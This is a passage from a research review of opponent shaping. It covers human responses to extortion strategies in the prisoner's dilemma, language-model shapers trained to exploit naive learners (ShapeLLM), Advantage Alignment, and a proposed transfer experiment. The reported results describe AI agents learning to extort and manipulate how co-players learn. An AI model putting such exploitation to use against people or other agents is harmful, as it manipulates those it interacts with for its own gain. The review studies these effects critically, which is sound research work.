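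The trained mechanism produced higher average payoffs than all four rules, both with people and in simulation. Balaguer and colleagues show this only in a plot and report no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the simulated advantage remained with people. Many people also dropped out, and random moves replaced theirs. The researchers excluded these moves, which were 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the people who stayed had still played with partly random partners. The paper doesn't report whether more people left under some mechanisms than others.

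One comparison is with a rule that divides the pool in proportion to contributions. Each participant gets back 1.6 times what they contributed, so contributing everything earns the most. No mechanism can improve on that final outcome, so the trained mechanism's lead over this rule in simulation must come from raising contributions sooner. Under the proportional rule, a simulated participant with an endowment of 0.3 would raise the fraction it contributes by only 0.018 per step. The trained mechanism's incentives evidently move such learners faster, and they seem to have worked on people too.

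This is direct evidence of transfer to a very different learner, but the mechanism was a fixed policy aimed at making its co-players better off. People may respond differently to a shaper that takes the larger share for itself.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested the less friendly case with hand-designed strategies. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The researchers didn't tell them what they were playing against or how long the game would last. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and each point was worth 10 cents.

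Two of the four programs were extortioners. The stronger one kept its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at three times the student's, as in the earlier derivation, and the milder one at one and a half times. The other two were generous strategies, which always cooperate after mutual cooperation and let the co-player earn at least as much as they do. All four made full cooperation the student's most profitable choice, and the two types gave similar incentives to cooperate. A learner that maximised only its own payoff should therefore have learned to cooperate with either.

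| Measure | Against extortioners | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |

The extortioners outscored the students they played, but they earned less than the generous programs did. The stronger extortioner averaged 1.92 points per round, about half the 3.73 it would have earned from a fully cooperative student. The more generous of the other two programs averaged 2.37.

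Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 0.11 points per round, while the extortioner lost 0.29. More than half of the students said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. However, simply copying the program's last move could produce much of the same pattern. Students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% after it had defected. Extortioners defect more often, so a student who copies their last move will cooperate less with them without meaning to punish them.

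The students may also have had too little time to learn. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested this with 256 students, using the stronger extortioner and the more generous program. Some games lasted 60 rounds and others 500, and the researchers told only some of the students that their opponent was a computer. Extortion outscored generosity only when students played 500 rounds and had been told this, by 2.94 points per round to 2.26. Under those conditions, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

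People's response thus depended on what they believed about the other player, even when that player used the same strategy. A concern for fairness could explain this. With an extortion factor of 3, the gap between the two payoffs is

$$s_{sh}-s_{co}=2\,(s_{co}-1)$$

so every point the person gains widens the gap by two. Against the more generous program, the gap runs the other way and equals $2(3-s_{co})$. It closes as the person's payoff rises to 3, so what pays best is also what is fairest.

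In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) compared the students' behaviour with two simulated learning rules. A selfish learner accepts a small change of strategy only if it raises its own payoff. The other learner sometimes accepts a change that raises the two players' total payoff and sometimes one that narrows the gap between their payoffs, and it puts more weight on the gap when the gap is large. The students did not cooperate fully with the extortioner, and only the second learner reproduced this. In their last three rounds, students cooperated 85.4% of the time with the more generous program but only 33.3% with the stronger extortioner. The comparison covers two rules, so others may fit as well. Hilbe is also an author of both papers.

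Experiments with people also show that the success of extortion depends on the setting. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion led cooperation to break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortioners in a treatment with partner replacement earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for players in the same role who didn't extort. Players chose whether to extort, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

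These results weaken the argument that a meta-learned shaper's extortion carries over to any learner, because that argument assumed a co-player that pursues only its own payoff. A shaper that had learned extortion from naive learners could earn less from people than it would by cooperating, especially if they thought they were playing another person. One remedy would be to add McAvoy and colleagues' fairness-minded learner to the training population, since it is easy to simulate and would penalise a shaper for demanding too much.

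A direct test against people is feasible because SHAPER and DUOS need only the moves and their own payoffs, which they would also have in such a game. The main obstacle is time, since a lifetime in Lee and colleagues' tournament lasts 1,000 rounds, twice as many as in the longest of these human experiments.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, a training method that adapts SHAPER's approach to language models. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model tuned to follow instructions. Each move is a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner's prompt describes the game and gives the last joint move. After each 20-round match, PPO updates a small set of added weights to raise the learner's payoff.

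The shaper's prompt also counts how often each joint move has occurred so far in the lifetime, which lasts five matches. Its own weights change only when the lifetime ends. In the tests that followed training, each pair averaged these payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
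| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A lone defector gets 4 points in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper was exploiting its co-player almost every round. The co-player's 0.10 is below the mutual-defection payoff, so the shaper was benefiting from its co-player's failure to learn, as M-FOS did with its naive learner. This may be because a model that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so PPO gets little evidence that defecting earns more points. If so, a co-player that explores more might avoid being exploited.

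These scores are also further from a held-out test than most matched scores, because the shaper seems to have trained with a single co-player and then played the same one in the test. The researchers set both players' starting policies at the beginning of training, and the paper doesn't describe introducing a new co-player for each lifetime.

The paper does vary the co-player in several ways, but nearly always with a newly trained shaper:

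| Property | What the researchers tried | New shaper for each version? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gemma-2-2b-it only | – |
| Starting behaviour | About 75%, 50% or 25% initial cooperation | Yes |
| Prompt | Payoffs in a table, or actions in reverse order | Yes |
| Learning settings | One set, with slower learning in matching pennies | – |
| Match length | 20, 50 or 100 rounds | No |

No test changed the co-player's learning rule, and none changed its model, prompt, starting behaviour or learning settings after the shaper had finished training. ShapeLLM trained a successful shaper for each of these co-players, with scores between 3.50 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the results don't show that one shaper can handle them all. The researchers also adjusted some of the shaper's training settings between cases. Scores barely changed in longer matches, but those matches used the same co-player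 as in training.

Starting behaviour could matter a lot to a frozen shaper. In a control experiment on Chicken, neither player was a shaper, but one had extra information about the match so far. The better-informed player averaged 2.60 points and its opponent 1.38. When the researchers changed the letters that the opponent used for its two moves, which altered its initial behaviour, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. A simple transfer test would pair each of the three prisoner's dilemma shapers that trained against different starting behaviours with fresh copies of the co-players that the other two trained against.

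ShapeLLM's prompt may also make unfamiliar learning rules hard to recognise. Its counts of joint moves cover the whole lifetime and don't preserve their order. If the shaper always cooperates, a co-player that defects for one match and cooperates in the next leaves the same counts as one that does the reverse. The last joint move is then the shaper's only evidence of whether its co-player is becoming more or less cooperative.

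### A frozen language model and a new learner

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came closer to a test on a held-out learning rule. They trained language models with Advantage Alignment, one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues left out of their tournament. Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to its advantage $A^1_t$, which measures how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

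$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ gives less weight to older rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well recently, training reinforces actions that benefit the other agent. If it has done badly, training discourages them. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad.

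During training, the agent played against current and earlier versions of itself. Piche and colleagues then froze it and let a naive learner train against it. They report that the learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and moved towards cooperation. By contrast, naively trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, when that model used little reasoning. In one of the study's three games, players can exchange messages before they divide a set of coins, which gives them more ways to influence a co-player than single-token moves do.

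Unlike the ShapeLLM experiments, this test changed the co-player's learning rule after training. However, Advantage Alignment is a hand-derived method and the frozen agent is a fixed policy. Its success fits the earlier argument that good incentives can carry over between learners, but it doesn't show that a language model can recognise how an unfamiliar co-player learns and adjust to it.

Two papers from 2026 test language models against held-out opponents, but neither studies shaping. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the interests of the party they represent, always against the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training reduced one agent's information leakage by 43.42 percentage points against that model and by 37.55 against Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had not faced in training, so 86.5% of the improvement carried over. This measures how well the agent resists a new opponent, not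 whether it influences what the opponent learns.

In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), transfer varied with the agent's role. After training on play against a program that models how others learn, one version of the agent scored 1.9 as a seeker against GPT-5.4 but −14.7 as a hider. Hiding may be harder, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also did worse as a hider against the training opponent, scoring −11.1 compared with −4.9 as a seeker.

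### Learning in weights and in context

The naive learner in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* learns through weight updates. Its prompt shows only the last joint move, so it can learn little from context. Many deployed models instead keep their weights fixed during a conversation and change their behaviour as the transcript grows. Weis and colleagues showed that agents can learn to extort a co-player that adapts in context, but each extortioner had trained against the same agent it exploited.

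The two kinds of learner could respond to a shaper very differently. A weight learner plays one policy for a whole match and changes it afterwards, whereas an in-context learner can react within a few rounds. Weight changes also persist after the encounter, but an in-context learner returns to its original behaviour if the researchers delete the transcript.

To test transfer between them, researchers could start with one language model and vary two things separately:

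| | Prompt shows only the last joint move | Prompt shows all earlier play |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights fixed** | No learning | Learning in context |
| **Weights updated after each match** | Learning through weights | Both |

Researchers would train a shaper against the weight learner, freeze the shaper's weights and test it against the in-context learner, then repeat the experiment with the two learners swapped. Each test would need a matched shaper and a naive learner in the shaper's place for comparison. Testing against the co-player that doesn't learn would measure how much the shaper can earn without changing its co-player's behaviour.

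The two learners should also adapt at similar speeds, which the researchers could check with tit-for-tat, as described earlier. The longer prompt may change the model's behaviour before it has learned anything useful, so they would also need to compare the two learners' opening moves. If a shaper trained on the weight learner still did much worse against the in-context learner, a likely cause would be that the in-context learner can adapt during a match, while the weight learner adapts only between matches. The researchers could test this by rerunning the in-context learner's matches with a transcript that updates only after each match.
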